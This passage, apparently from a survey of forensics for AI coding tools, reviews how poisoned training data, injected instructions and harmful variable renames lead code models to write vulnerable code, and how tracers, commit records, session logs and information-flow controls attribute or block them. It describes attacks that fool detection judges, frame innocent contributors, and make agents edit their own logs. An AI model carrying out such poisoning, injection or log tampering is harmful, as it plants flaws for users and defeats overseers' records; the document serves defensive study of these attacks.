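CodeTracer (July 2026) deals with code, but it investigates poisoned training data rather than poisoned context. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a code completion model on public files. An attacker has added files that train the model to write vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger appears, such as a particular comment. After a user reports a bad completion, the company wants to know which files caused it.

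CodeTracer first has a language model turn the bad completion into a structured description of the flaw, called a "fingerprint". The fingerprint includes the vulnerable snippet and the ways an attacker might disguise it. CodeTracer then compares the snippet's embedding with that of every function in the training files and keeps the 500 most similar files. Finally, a language model checks whether each of these files shows the unsafe behaviour described in the fingerprint.

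The researchers mixed 80,000 clean Python files with 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for an attack that needs several variants of each file. They tested eight attacks on three types of flaw: web templates that don't escape a visitor's input, connections made without checking the server's identity, and programs that accept connections from any network. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 17% to 89% before. Each trace cost about 33 cents.

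Gao and colleagues also adapted the five question-answering methods to this task, with poor results. ContextCite and TracLLM each missed between 58% and 99% of the poisoned files, and RAGOrigin missed between 46% and 94%. These methods look for text in the prompt that influences a model's output, but the poisoned files had influenced the model during training, so the results don't show that the methods would fail on code in a prompt.

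CodeTracer's approach might also work when a tool retrieves vulnerable code, because the bad output usually resembles the planted example in that case too. Gao and colleagues suggest extending the approach to agents, though they expect this to be harder.

### Why a flagged item is often innocent

In the test of the simplest attack on web templates, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, an error rate of 0.05%. Because only 20 files were poisoned, about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. This is an example of the base-rate problem. When poisoned files are rare, even a small error rate among clean files can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

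The same thing can happen with a single prompt. Suppose that one of 50 items is poisoned, and that a judge makes errors at the worst rates in RAGForensics' main experiments. It flags the poisoned item with probability 0.968, and flags each of the 49 clean items with probability 0.027. The expected share of flagged items that are poisoned is then:

$$\frac{0.968}{0.968 + 49 \times 0.027} = \frac{0.968}{2.291} \approx 0.42$$

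A flagged item would be the poisoned one only about 42% of the time. This figure is illustrative, since it combines the worst results from two different experiments and assumes that error rates for encyclopedia passages and web pages also hold for source files. With 500 items, which a long agent session could easily reach, the same calculation gives about 7%.

Zhang and colleagues got much better results with RAGForensics because poisoned texts were common in their experiments. They planted five for each question, and the search stopped after finding five clean ones, so around half of the texts the judge checked were poisoned. At that proportion, with the same error rates, about 97% of flagged texts would be poisoned.

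The judge is still useful in the 50-item case because it cuts the list to an average of two or three items. An investigator can then run the counterfactual test many times on each of them, which would take a lot of compute for all 50. The danger is that the investigator stops at the judge's flag and treats it as a finding against whoever wrote the item.

### A harmless rename

Attacks that work by renaming variables or functions are the hardest to trace. In one of Štorek and colleagues' examples, GPT 4.1 left out a line-break check after a greeting function was renamed `configuredtargets`. A RAGForensics judge would have to decide whether this function tries to induce a missing check in unrelated code, and the sensible answer is no. RAGOrigin is designed for poisoned texts that resemble the user's request, which this one doesn't. CodeTracer's final prompt includes an instruction to ignore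 minor variable renamings, which makes sense when a rename disguises vulnerable code but not when the rename is the attack.

Methods that remove items from the context have a better chance of finding the cause because they don't depend on malicious-looking text. But removal may be the wrong change to test. Suppose the model includes the check when it sees the greeting function under its old name, but omits it when the function has the new name or is missing. Removing the renamed function then makes no difference, so the file looks irrelevant, even though restoring the old name would bring the check back.

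The investigator should compare the output from the original prompt with the output from the same prompt with one commit undone. If that commit renamed something, they have to restore the old name everywhere it appears, or the code in the prompt will no longer make sense. They can avoid testing every commit separately by borrowing the method of `git bisect`, which programmers use to track down ordinary bugs. It tests a version halfway through the history, then repeats this on whichever half contains the change. If 64 commits affected the prompt and one of them introduced the flaw, six rounds would find it.

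Štorek and colleagues' Copilot demonstration is good evidence that such a comparison can work, but they already knew which edit to examine. An investigator would have to choose among many edits, and the prompt would also contain search results and earlier messages.

Bisection can also implicate the wrong person. Harmful renames tend to compound, so an attacker could make several that aren't enough on their own to make the model write the flaw. If a colleague's innocent commit then adds just enough to cause it, the search would find that commit. To catch this, the investigator should also undo the earlier renames while leaving the colleague's commit in place.

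### Reruns that disagree and models that are gone

The same prompt can produce different answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on RAGOrigin, so one rerun proves little. If the flaw appears in 10 of 10 runs with the suspect commit and 0 of 10 without it, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If it appears in 6 of 10 runs with the commit and 3 of 10 without it, the evidence is weak, because a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise about 18% of the time even if the commit had no effect.

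Testing many items makes this worse. If an investigator tests 50 items and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, they should expect two or three harmless items to look like the cause. It helps to use the first round to find the most likely cause, then test that item again with fresh runs.

Even if planted code makes vulnerable answers more common, it may not have caused a particular one. Code Llama gave 79 vulnerable answers with Gadey and colleagues' planted code and 25 without it. If the planted code never prevented a flaw, 25 of the 79, or about a third, would have been vulnerable anyway. An investigator with one vulnerable answer would therefore need to rerun that request without the planted code.

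Reruns also require the same model, and vendors withdraw old ones. Wang and colleagues' AttnTrace partly solves this because it can use an open model as a substitute. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to trace answers that GPT-5 had given after reading injected instructions. It found 92% of the malicious passages, and removing the passages it identified reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. They also had GPT-4o-mini review a research paper containing hidden instructions to recommend acceptance. The Llama model picked out the passage with the instructions from more than 18,000 words.

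A substitute model probably works well for testing injected instructions because different models interpret them in much the same way. It may not work for testing a rename. The search that found `configuredtargets` tested names on GPT 4.1 in one context, and there is no obvious reason for a different model to respond to that name in the same way. If the substitute writes safe code with both names, the rename could still have caused the bad output.

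The harness matters too, because the vendor may have changed the system prompt or the agent's tools since the flaw appeared. An investigator with a stored copy of the exact prompt at least doesn't have to reconstruct it. If an agent wrote the code, the investigator would need the prompt from the step where it wrote the flawed code, since the agent might read different files if rerun from the developer's first request.

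### Making an innocent source look guilty

An attacker who expects an investigation has a reason to mislead it, and the easiest way may be to lie about the output. RAGOrigin and CodeTracer both rely on users to report bad answers honestly, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a fabricated report could mislead CodeTracer. Someone who wanted a competitor's example removed from a collection could claim that a tool had produced vulnerable code resembling it. The researchers suggest having a person screen reports first. Reproducing the bad output from a stored prompt would be a stronger check and should come before any tracing.

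Attackers can also address the judge directly. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to poisoned texts claiming that they would lead to the correct answer, and RAGForensics still missed at most 2.3% of them. Gao and colleagues added comments to malicious code that described it as a test and asked the judge not to analyse it, and CodeTracer still performed well. Both experiments tested whether poisoned texts could avoid detection, though, and resisting that attack doesn't guarantee resisting one that makes the judge blame a harmless text.

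The counterfactual test is harder to fool because it depends on the model's behavior, not on claims in the text. But it finds causes, and an attacker can make an innocent person's work one of them. For example, an attacker might choose a rename that does harm only in combination with a function a colleague wrote years ago. Undoing the rename or removing the function would each eliminate the flaw, so Shapley values would assign them equal blame, although only the rename is an attack.

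### From the item to a person's intent

Once the investigator knows which item caused the flaw, they still have to find out which commit added that item, which account made the commit, who was using the account, and what that person intended.

`git blame` shows which commit last changed a line, but an earlier commit may have introduced the harmful text. If a colleague later reformatted the file, their name may appear instead, so the investigator has to trace the text back through earlier versions. Web pages, issue comments and results from an MCP server have no commit, so they can change or disappear without leaving a record in the project's history.

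Whoever makes a Git commit can set the author's name and email address to anything. A hosting service's log of which account uploaded the commit is better evidence. A cryptographic signature is better still, though it only proves that the signer had the key.

It is hard to connect an account to a person because attackers steal accounts and access tokens, as they did in the Cline case. Coding agents make this harder because they often commit under a developer's name. The harmful text may have been written by an agent that read poisoned context in an earlier session. The investigator would then have to start again with that session's prompt, and the developer named on the commit might be another victim.

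Proving intent is usually the hardest step. The same rename could be an attack or ordinary cleanup, and rerunning the model won't show which. Evidence of preparation would help more. An attacker who ran Štorek and colleagues' search on a provider's model would have sent the provider thousands of prompts that differed only in the names used in the code. Running the search on an open model on their own computer would leave no record with a provider, but a name found that way might not work on the victim's model.

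## Records of which tool and session wrote the code

Suppose a developer accepts a vulnerable completion and commits it. `git log` shows the developer's name, a date and a message, and `git blame` puts the same name next to every new line. Neither command shows that a model wrote the code, or that someone else had renamed a variable in the model's context. Counterfactual tests could establish this, but they need the original prompt, which isn't in the repository.

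Developers and vendors have devised several records to add to this history. Most identify the tool, model or session that wrote the code, but few include what the model had read.

### Trailers in commit messages

The simplest record is a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message. Claude Code normally adds one that begins `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. Some other agents commit under their own accounts, such as `cursoragent`.

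Trailers are easy to change or leave out. Horikawa, Li and colleagues point out in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that Claude Code users can replace its trailer with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. A trailer can also appear on code that no AI tool helped write. In April 2026, Microsoft changed a default setting in VS Code, and the editor began adding `Co-authored-by: Copilot` to commits that people had written themselves. According to It's FOSS, this happened even to developers who had disabled Copilot, and Microsoft reversed the change after developers noticed.

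*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI tools' role in security fixes, treats trailers only as signs of possible AI involvement, because Git metadata is self-declared. An insider could therefore write a vulnerability by hand and add Claude's trailer to shift the blame to the tool.

Missing trailers are the more common problem. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. In an October 2025 snapshot, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, only 3.3% of them under its bot account. They identified the rest from text in the commit messages. In a December 2024 snapshot, 28,909 projects contained a Cursor configuration file, but no commit carried a trace of Cursor.

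Software can't reliably make up for missing records by recognising AI-written commits. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from millions of commits and trained detectors to separate agents' work from people's. About 6% of the test commits were by agents. Only a third of the commits flagged by the best detector had originally carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned AI work, so the detector may be more accurate than this figure suggests, but nobody can check. Detection depended mostly on long commit messages and large changes, and much less on the code itself.

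Even projects that want trailers disagree about what to put in them. The Linux kernel used to ask contributors for the model's name and version, as in `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus`. In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening this to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that model names were free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated the change for comment and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already stripping the trailers out. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation now uses the short form. Kubernetes, another large open-source project, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids AI trailers in commits, according to a message on the Linux kernel mailing list.

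Brauner's argument makes sense for code review, where the reviewer has to judge the code whichever model wrote it. But an investigator needs to know which model it was, because rerunning a prompt requires the same model.

### Git AI

A trailer applies to a whole commit, which may mix a person's code with a model's. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, interviewed eight developers who found it hard to tell the two apart in their own projects. One wanted a tool to show which sections were AI-generated and which prompts produced them.

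Git AI links each AI-written line to the agent, model and session that produced it. Supported agents call `git ai checkpoint` whenever they change a file, which records what they changed. When the developer commits, Git AI combines these checkpoints into a log and attaches it to the commit as a Git note, which is text that Git stores separately from the commit. The log might show, for instance, that lines 2–24 of a file came from one prompt and lines 25–30 from another.

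Git AI keeps the conversations out of the repository. According to its description of the design, the notes link to transcripts on the developer's computer, in Git AI's cloud service or on a company's own server. A transcript could give an investigator much of what they need if it includes the text the agent read and someone has kept it. Git AI is now part of OpenAI, according to its website.

### Agent Trace

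Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a standard format that any tool could use to record AI contributions, whereas Git AI is a single product. Cursor published the proposal in January as a request for comments.

The basic unit is a trace record, which must have a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files. For each file, the record lists the conversations that contributed code and the line ranges each one produced. A contributor can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. Optional fields hold the model's name, the tool's name and version, the commit, a link to the conversation, and a hash of the code (a short value calculated from its text) for finding the code if it moves.

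To look up a line, a developer uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, opens the trace for that commit and finds the range that includes the line.

Cursor lists four non-goals for Agent Trace: tracking legal ownership, recording which training data influenced the output, assessing code quality, and requiring a particular interface. Agent Trace also leaves storage to whoever implements it, so there is no common rule on how long to keep records or who may read them.

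The specification requires so little that a record can be nearly useless. Its example of a minimal record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without naming the model, the tool or the commit. The schema requires a two-part version number, such as 1.0, but all the complete sample records, including this one, use 0.1.0. The error is easy to fix, but it suggests that few people had tested the format when Cursor published it.

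Announced support for the Agent Trace format is much easier to find than evidence of wide use. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) names Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode as supporters, along with Cognition itself, which makes the agent Devin. The list ends with "and others" but doesn't name Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw early signs of adoption in Cline, OpenCode and Git AI, and rated the format as worth assessing. In late November 2026, the specification was still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0.

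### What a record of lines 42 to 67 leaves out

Cursor's main example records that a model wrote lines 42 to 67 of a file. Determining what caused the model to write those lines requires its input, and a record can describe the output perfectly without including any of the input.

Štorek and colleagues' attack on Copilot shows what goes missing. Suppose that the renamed variable, `RAW_QUERIES`, is on line 3 of `polls/config.py`, and that the model then writes a vulnerable search feature in `polls/views.py`. An Agent Trace record of the completion might look like this, with invented values:

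```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "id": "3f0c2a9e-6b1d-4c57-9a48-d2e7b05f1c63",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T10:15:00Z",
  "vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "<commit with the search feature>"},
  "tool": {"name": "example-assistant", "version": "2.4.0"},
  "files": [{
    "path": "polls/views.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "<link to the conversation>",
      "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "example/coder-2"},
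      "ranges": [{"start_line": 42, "end_line": 67}]
    }]
  }]
}
```

Everything in this record is correct, and nothing in it points to `polls/config.py` or to the person who changed it. The investigator would also need the following:

| Missing information | What Agent Trace provides | What it would be here |
|---|---|---|
| Path of each context item | No field | `polls/config.py`, and every other file in the prompt |
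| Version of each item | No field; `revision` identifies the finished code | The commit that renamed the variable |
| Line range of each item | No field; `ranges` covers only the output | Line 3, if the tool sent only that line |
| Exact model version | Optional, and often ambiguous | The particular release behind the name `coder-2` |
| Settings | Only the tool's name and version | The temperature, the system prompt and the rules for gathering context |
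| Approvals | No field | Whether the developer accepted the code by hand or automatically |

The `model_id` field sometimes shows the model version, since it can include a release date. In Cursor's sample record, one model's name ends in a date, but the other is just `openai/gpt-4o`.

A vendor could put all of this in the format's open `metadata` field, or store the full prompt behind the conversation link. Cognition argues for the link because the context is too large to keep in the record. That is reasonable, but the record then depends on what the vendor has kept behind the link. An inline completion may not have a conversation to link to. If an agent used subagents, the link has to cover their conversations too.

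### Session logs and the draft standard

A session log comes closer to recording the input. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a common format that would let such logs serve as evidence long after the session. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. This version, published in February, was set to expire on August 23 because Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

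The format divides a session into messages, tool calls and their results, reasoning, and system events. If an agent runs `cat README.md`, the log can hold both the command and its output. An investigator could then read the text the agent received, even if someone has since edited the file. The format has no dedicated entry for the system prompt or for approvals, although tools may add their own fields.

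The draft also includes a section on which lines of code a session produced, with nearly the same fields as Agent Trace. Birkholz and Heldt say they haven't validated this section against real data and that no program generates it yet.

They based the format on 1,452 sessions from five coding tools, so the draft doubles as a survey of what those tools' own logs contained in early 2026:

| Information in the log | Tools that recorded it |
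|---|---|
| What the agent asked each tool to do | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, OpenCode |
| What the tool returned | Four of the five |
| Time of each step | All except Cursor |
| Model | All except Cursor |
| Working folder | Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode |
| Git branch | Claude Code, Codex |
| Repository address | Codex |

The second row matters most for poisoned context because a log without tool results shows that the agent opened an issue, but not what the issue contained at the time. A missing model name is nearly as bad. Codex's logs also contain some encrypted reasoning, which an investigator can't read without the key.

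Even the most complete of these logs may differ from what reached the model. The harness adds some code automatically, without a tool call, so the logs may not record it. Compaction may also have replaced part of the session with a summary. A copy of each request as the harness sent it would show what the model received.

How long session records last also depends on where they are stored. Some of the Cursor sessions that attackers reached in October 2026 were at least nine months old, but a developer can't count on records lasting that long. A vendor may delete them sooner, and a log on a laptop may be lost with the laptop.

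### What it would cost to keep the context

Some rough arithmetic suggests that storage overhead, one of Štorek and colleagues' explanations for the missing logs, is a weak reason not to keep the context. Assume a company with 500 developers, each of whom triggers 100 requests a day, and an average context of 100 kilobytes. Keeping every request in full takes

$$50{,}000 \times 100\ \text{kB} = 5\ \text{GB per day}$$

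or about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The company could save much less by storing pointers. A pointer identifies a piece of context by its path, the version of the file and the line range, and Git already holds the text. Assume 50 items per request and 64 bytes per pointer (36 for the path, 20 for Git's hash of the file and 8 for the lines). Each request then needs 3.2 kilobytes, and the total is

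$$50{,}000 \times 50 \times 64\ \text{B} = 160\ \text{MB per day}$$

or about 58 gigabytes a year. The hash also lets an investigator check that the text they recover is the text the tool sent.

All of these inputs are assumptions, and agents could raise them a lot because they resend the whole history after every tool call. If a turn has 200 calls and the prompt grows steadily to 400 kilobytes, storing every prompt separately takes about 40 megabytes. But each prompt begins with the previous one, so the tool can store the longest prompt once and mark where each earlier prompt ended, which takes little more than 400 kilobytes. It would have to save a new copy whenever compaction rewrote the history.

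Pointers work only for text that Git has stored. They can't recover a web page, an issue that its author has since edited, the output of a command, a result from an MCP server or an unsaved edit. These include most of the channels open to strangers, so the tool should keep full copies of them. If they make up a fifth of the context, the company needs about 1.2 gigabytes a day for copies and pointers together. Pointers to committed files can fail too, because Git eventually deletes commits that no branch uses any more.

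### Secrets, forged records and lost lines

Privacy is a stronger objection than storage. A full log collects whatever the agent saw, including customers' data, unpublished code and passwords like those in Cursor's old sessions. Cognition says an advantage of links is that they keep personal data out of the trace, but they only move the data to the vendor's server. Pointers are safer because they contain no text, and reading the context also requires access to the repository. Removing passwords from a log before storing it also helps, and should rarely affect a rerun.

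Cognition suggests using Agent Trace for management dashboards that compare people's and agents' contributions. A developer who expects the log to affect their performance review has a reason to turn it off, and then there won't be a record to check after an attack.

Most of these records are also easy to forge. A trailer is plain text. Git AI keeps its logs in Git notes, which aren't part of the commit, so someone can change a note without changing the commit's hash or breaking its signature. Git AI advises treating the logs as immutable. The hashes in Cursor's examples use MurmurHash, which is good for finding code that has moved but wasn't designed to resist an attacker. If an injected instruction can make the agent run commands, it can probably also make the agent edit its session log on the developer's computer.

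Birkholz and Heldt's format lets a tool sign each record cryptographically. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the holder of the key signed it. It doesn't show that the record was complete or true to begin with. If the key is on the computer where the agent runs, a misled agent might be able to use it. Sending each entry straight to a server that accepts additions but not changes would protect the records better, because an attacker could stop later entries but not erase earlier ones.

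Ordinary work destroys records too. In Git, a rebase replays commits on top of newer ones and gives each replayed commit a new identifier. An Agent Trace record that refers to the old identifier then no longer matches any commit in the rewritten history, and Cursor's specification leaves this problem to the tools that implement Agent Trace. Git AI carries its line records through rebases, merges and squashes (which combine several commits into one). In October 2025, it still lost track of AI-written code that a developer copied and pasted, and a formatting tool could cause it to attribute an AI's lines to a human. Its developers were then working on both problems.

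Attribution is harder when code has been edited, because it may no longer have a single author. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code had undergone further changes. Agent Trace can label edited lines `mixed`, but if a developer deleted a safety check from a model's code, the label won't show whether the developer or the model left it out, while the model's original output would.

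### Vibe Security Radar

The best-known use of these records is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public count of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. It starts from published security advisories, most of which have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability.

For each advisory, the system looks for the commit that fixed the flaw and uses `git blame` to find the commit that introduced it. It then searches that commit for trailers, bot addresses and other signatures of AI tools. If it finds one, a language model examines the fix to identify the flaw, then assesses whether the AI-written commit caused it. This step is needed because a commit can touch the same file but be unrelated to the vulnerability.

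By March 24, 2026, the Radar had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and the system couldn't trace the rest. The monthly count of linked vulnerabilities rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. Wider use of tools that sign their commits could explain part of that rise.

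The project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, puts the true number at five to ten times the count. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*) that the agent OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code. Its developers had stripped most of the traces, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases. His multiplier is an informed guess, since nobody knows how many of the rest an AI tool caused. Claude Code appears most often in the count, which Zhao attributes mainly to the signature it leaves on its work. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The Radar therefore can't show which tool writes the safest code.

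Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* describes plans to recognise AI code from its style instead of its signatures. Horikawa and colleagues' results suggest this will be difficult.

A more basic limitation for studying poisoned context is that the Radar has no access to the prompt. It can establish that a commit with Claude's trailer introduced a flaw, but if an attacker had caused one of the 78 vulnerabilities by renaming a variable or planting an example, the Radar couldn't distinguish it from a mistake the model made on its own. The count is therefore not evidence that such attacks are either common or rare.

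### Matching code to training data

Some tools trace the "provenance" of generated code in a different sense, by searching for public code that it resembles. This is usually done because a model may have reproduced someone's work without credit or in breach of its licence.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built HybridSourceTracker, which converts a fragment of code into an embedding and retrieves the 100 most similar snippets from a model's training data. It then ranks these by how many short sequences of characters they share with the fragment, a method universities have long used to detect copied homework. In tests on 100,000 snippets with some of the names changed, HybridSourceTracker was about as accurate as the older method alone on 30-token fragments, and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens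 or more. It also scales much better to very large collections.

This works only if the training data can be searched, which rules out most commercial models. Gurioli and colleagues also caution that a match identifies a possible source but doesn't prove that the model memorised it.

After a poisoning attack, a match could even mislead the investigator. Suppose an attacker copies a vulnerable function from an old public project and plants it where the victim's tool will retrieve it. The model's output will resemble the public project, which may well be in the training data. The investigator might then conclude from the match that the model learned the flaw in training, when it had copied the flaw from its prompt.

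## Keeping track of where the model's input came from

A coding tool could prevent that mistake by labeling each piece of context with its origin as it arrives, such as "issue 312, outside account", and passing the label on to whatever the model produces from it. The harness could check the labels before running a command and refuse if a stranger's text might have prompted it. If something went wrong anyway, an investigator could use the labels to list what the model had read.

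### Provenance graphs

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins work from audit logs, in which the operating system records events such as a program opening a file. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes how software turns these logs into a provenance graph. Its nodes are running programs, files and network connections, and its edges show which of them affected which. Backward tracing follows the edges from the damage to its cause, while forward tracing follows them from a known bad source to everything it affected.

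Forward tracing can also help repair the damage. *ANCORA* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces every file and database change that followed from one malicious web request, then restores an earlier copy of the data and replays only the legitimate changes. It recovered the correct state with 99.9% accuracy in tests on ten web applications.

A graph for a coding tool could have files, issues, web pages, model calls and commits as its nodes. An investigator could trace a vulnerable commit back to the prompt that led to it. A team that found a poisoned README could trace forward to every session that had read it, and to the code those sessions wrote. The forward search is probably easier to use, because the team only needs a list of code to check and doesn't have to prove what caused what.

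Tracing gets difficult when one node has many inputs. The log records what a program read and wrote but not what happened inside it, so the graph has to connect every output to everything the program had already read. Inam and colleagues call this dependency explosion. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), these graphs can have over a million edges, while technical managers in one survey wanted about 10 to 100.

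A language model is an extreme case of such a node, because any part of its context may influence any part of its output. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session, and each result stays in the context. The model's first response after a tool call depends on one result, the second on two, and so on, so the number of edges is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 200 = 20{,}100$$

Intrusion researchers reduce the problem by splitting a long-running program into units of work. A web server's work, for instance, can be split by request, because one request usually has nothing to do with the next. A coding tool could treat each session or subagent as a unit, though memory notes carry text from one session to the next. A single session has no obvious place to split, because the model reads the accumulated context each time it runs.

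### Restricting what labelled text can influence

Information-flow control treats every input as if it influenced the model and limits what the agent can do accordingly, so there is no need to determine which input did.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the usual rules. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$). Anything the model produces gets the combined label of all its inputs:

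$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

One untrusted item among 50 therefore makes the whole output untrusted. A separate confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and text based on two documents may go only to people who may read both.

Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential action, such as running a command, only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The wording of an injection doesn't affect this check, as long as the labels and the policy are right.

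The simplest version of this would stop an agent from running commands for the rest of a session after it reads one stranger's issue. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, try to avoid that by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. They build on a design by Willison in which a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools.

In CaMeL, the planning model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels on each value. The quarantined model can extract a value, such as a date, from a web page, but the page's contents can't change the plan.

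*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible system called FIDES. It stores untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without their contents entering its context. The planning model can also query the quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed format. If the task requires the full text, the planning model can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts its later actions. Microsoft now includes FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

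### What the restrictions cost

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks while exposed to injections. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a basic agent under the same policies, and 16% more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the policy checks off, FIDES's additional mechanisms reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

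Kolluri and colleagues report that designs of this kind reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30% compared with an unrestricted agent. They argue that this comparison is unfair, because it counts a blocked action as a failure even though a real agent could ask the user to approve it. Real agents without labels already ask for many approvals. Basic information-flow control reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

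Looser designs may complete more tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the agent that reads untrusted text keep using any tools its labels permit. With policies enforced, its design completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks as CaMeL. Both designs resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies off, so this test can't show whether the looser one is less safe.

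Fixing a bug from a stranger's report is hard for all of these designs. The agent can't know which file to edit until it has read the report, so it can't plan everything in advance. With FIDES, it would have to open the report and then get approval for each command. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, lets the user endorse a piece of text once, after which the agent treats it as trusted. For an email with ten tasks, it asks the user once instead of ten times.

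Endorsement would also leave a useful record of who vouched for which text. But in the Azure DevOps attack, the reviewer couldn't see the instructions that reached the agent. A tool that asks for endorsement should therefore show the raw text, or the user may vouch for something they haven't seen.

Combining all the labels also produces many false connections. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with its own system, NeuroTaint, on 140 cases in which nothing from the untrusted source had affected the result. FIDES flagged 94 of them and NeuroTaint flagged one. In another 40 cases, untrusted text did influence what the agent decided to do. FIDES missed 23 of these and NeuroTaint missed three. FIDES's misses are surprising, since its design is supposed to err on the side of flagging, and they may reflect how the researchers set FIDES up.

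*Sightline* (2026) also tries to keep only the labels of inputs that affected the output. In its AgentDojo test, a policy modelled on FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls. More precise labels would help investigators as well as users, because there would be fewer sources to examine.

### Agent-Sentry

Information-flow control needs someone to write policies. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, March 2026) instead uses records of earlier runs to learn what an agent normally does. It builds a provenance graph whose nodes are the user's request and each tool call. An edge shows where a tool call got one of its arguments, such as an email recipient or a file name.

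From the graph, Agent-Sentry calculates how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to an argument $a$:

$$\text{depth}(a) = \max_{c \,\in\, \text{sources}(a)} \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \text{ is not an untrusted retrieval} \\ 1 + \max\limits_{b \,\in\, \text{args}(c)} \text{depth}(b) & \text{if } c \text{ is an untrusted retrieval} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix issue 312. The agent fetches the issue, follows a link in it to a web page, and installs a package the page recommends. The issue number came from the user, so its depth is 0. The web address came from the issue, so its depth is 1. The package name came from the web page, so its depth is 2.

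Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as a sign that an injection has passed through several sources. In coding, that depth would often occur without an injection, since issues link to documentation and documentation names packages. Agent-Sentry sensibly uses depth as only one of 17 measurements.

A classifier uses these measurements to allow the action, block it or mark it as unclear. For unclear actions, the system checks sensitive values against a list from earlier legitimate runs. If the action is still unclear, a language model judges whether it fits the user's request. On the researchers' own benchmark of 5,380 runs, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of successful attacks. Only 3.1% of decisions needed the language model.

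The abstract gives slightly lower figures for AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. Those come from a version with hand-defined rules in place of the trained classifier, and the researchers fitted it on the same runs they used to test it. Results on runs it hadn't seen are a better guide:

| System, tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Legitimate use preserved | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
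| Agent-Sentry, fitted and tested on the same runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Agent-Sentry, tested on held-out runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, fitted only on the researchers' own benchmark | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% |

CaMeL blocked the most attacks but made the agents much less useful. These benchmarks include more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo alone, and such tasks are hard to plan in advance.

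The GitHub agent, the closest to a coding tool, did worse than average. In the held-out test, Agent-Sentry preserved 76.9% of the GitHub agent's legitimate runs, probably 10 out of 13. Sequeira and colleagues explain that GitHub tasks often legitimately take values from issue text, so normal work looks like an attack.

Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from, so an injection that misleads the model could also affect that report. This weakness matters for investigations too. The system checks some of the claims against the original text, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the problem without removing it. A harness can record much more reliably which files it put into the prompt, but that record doesn't show which of them the model used.

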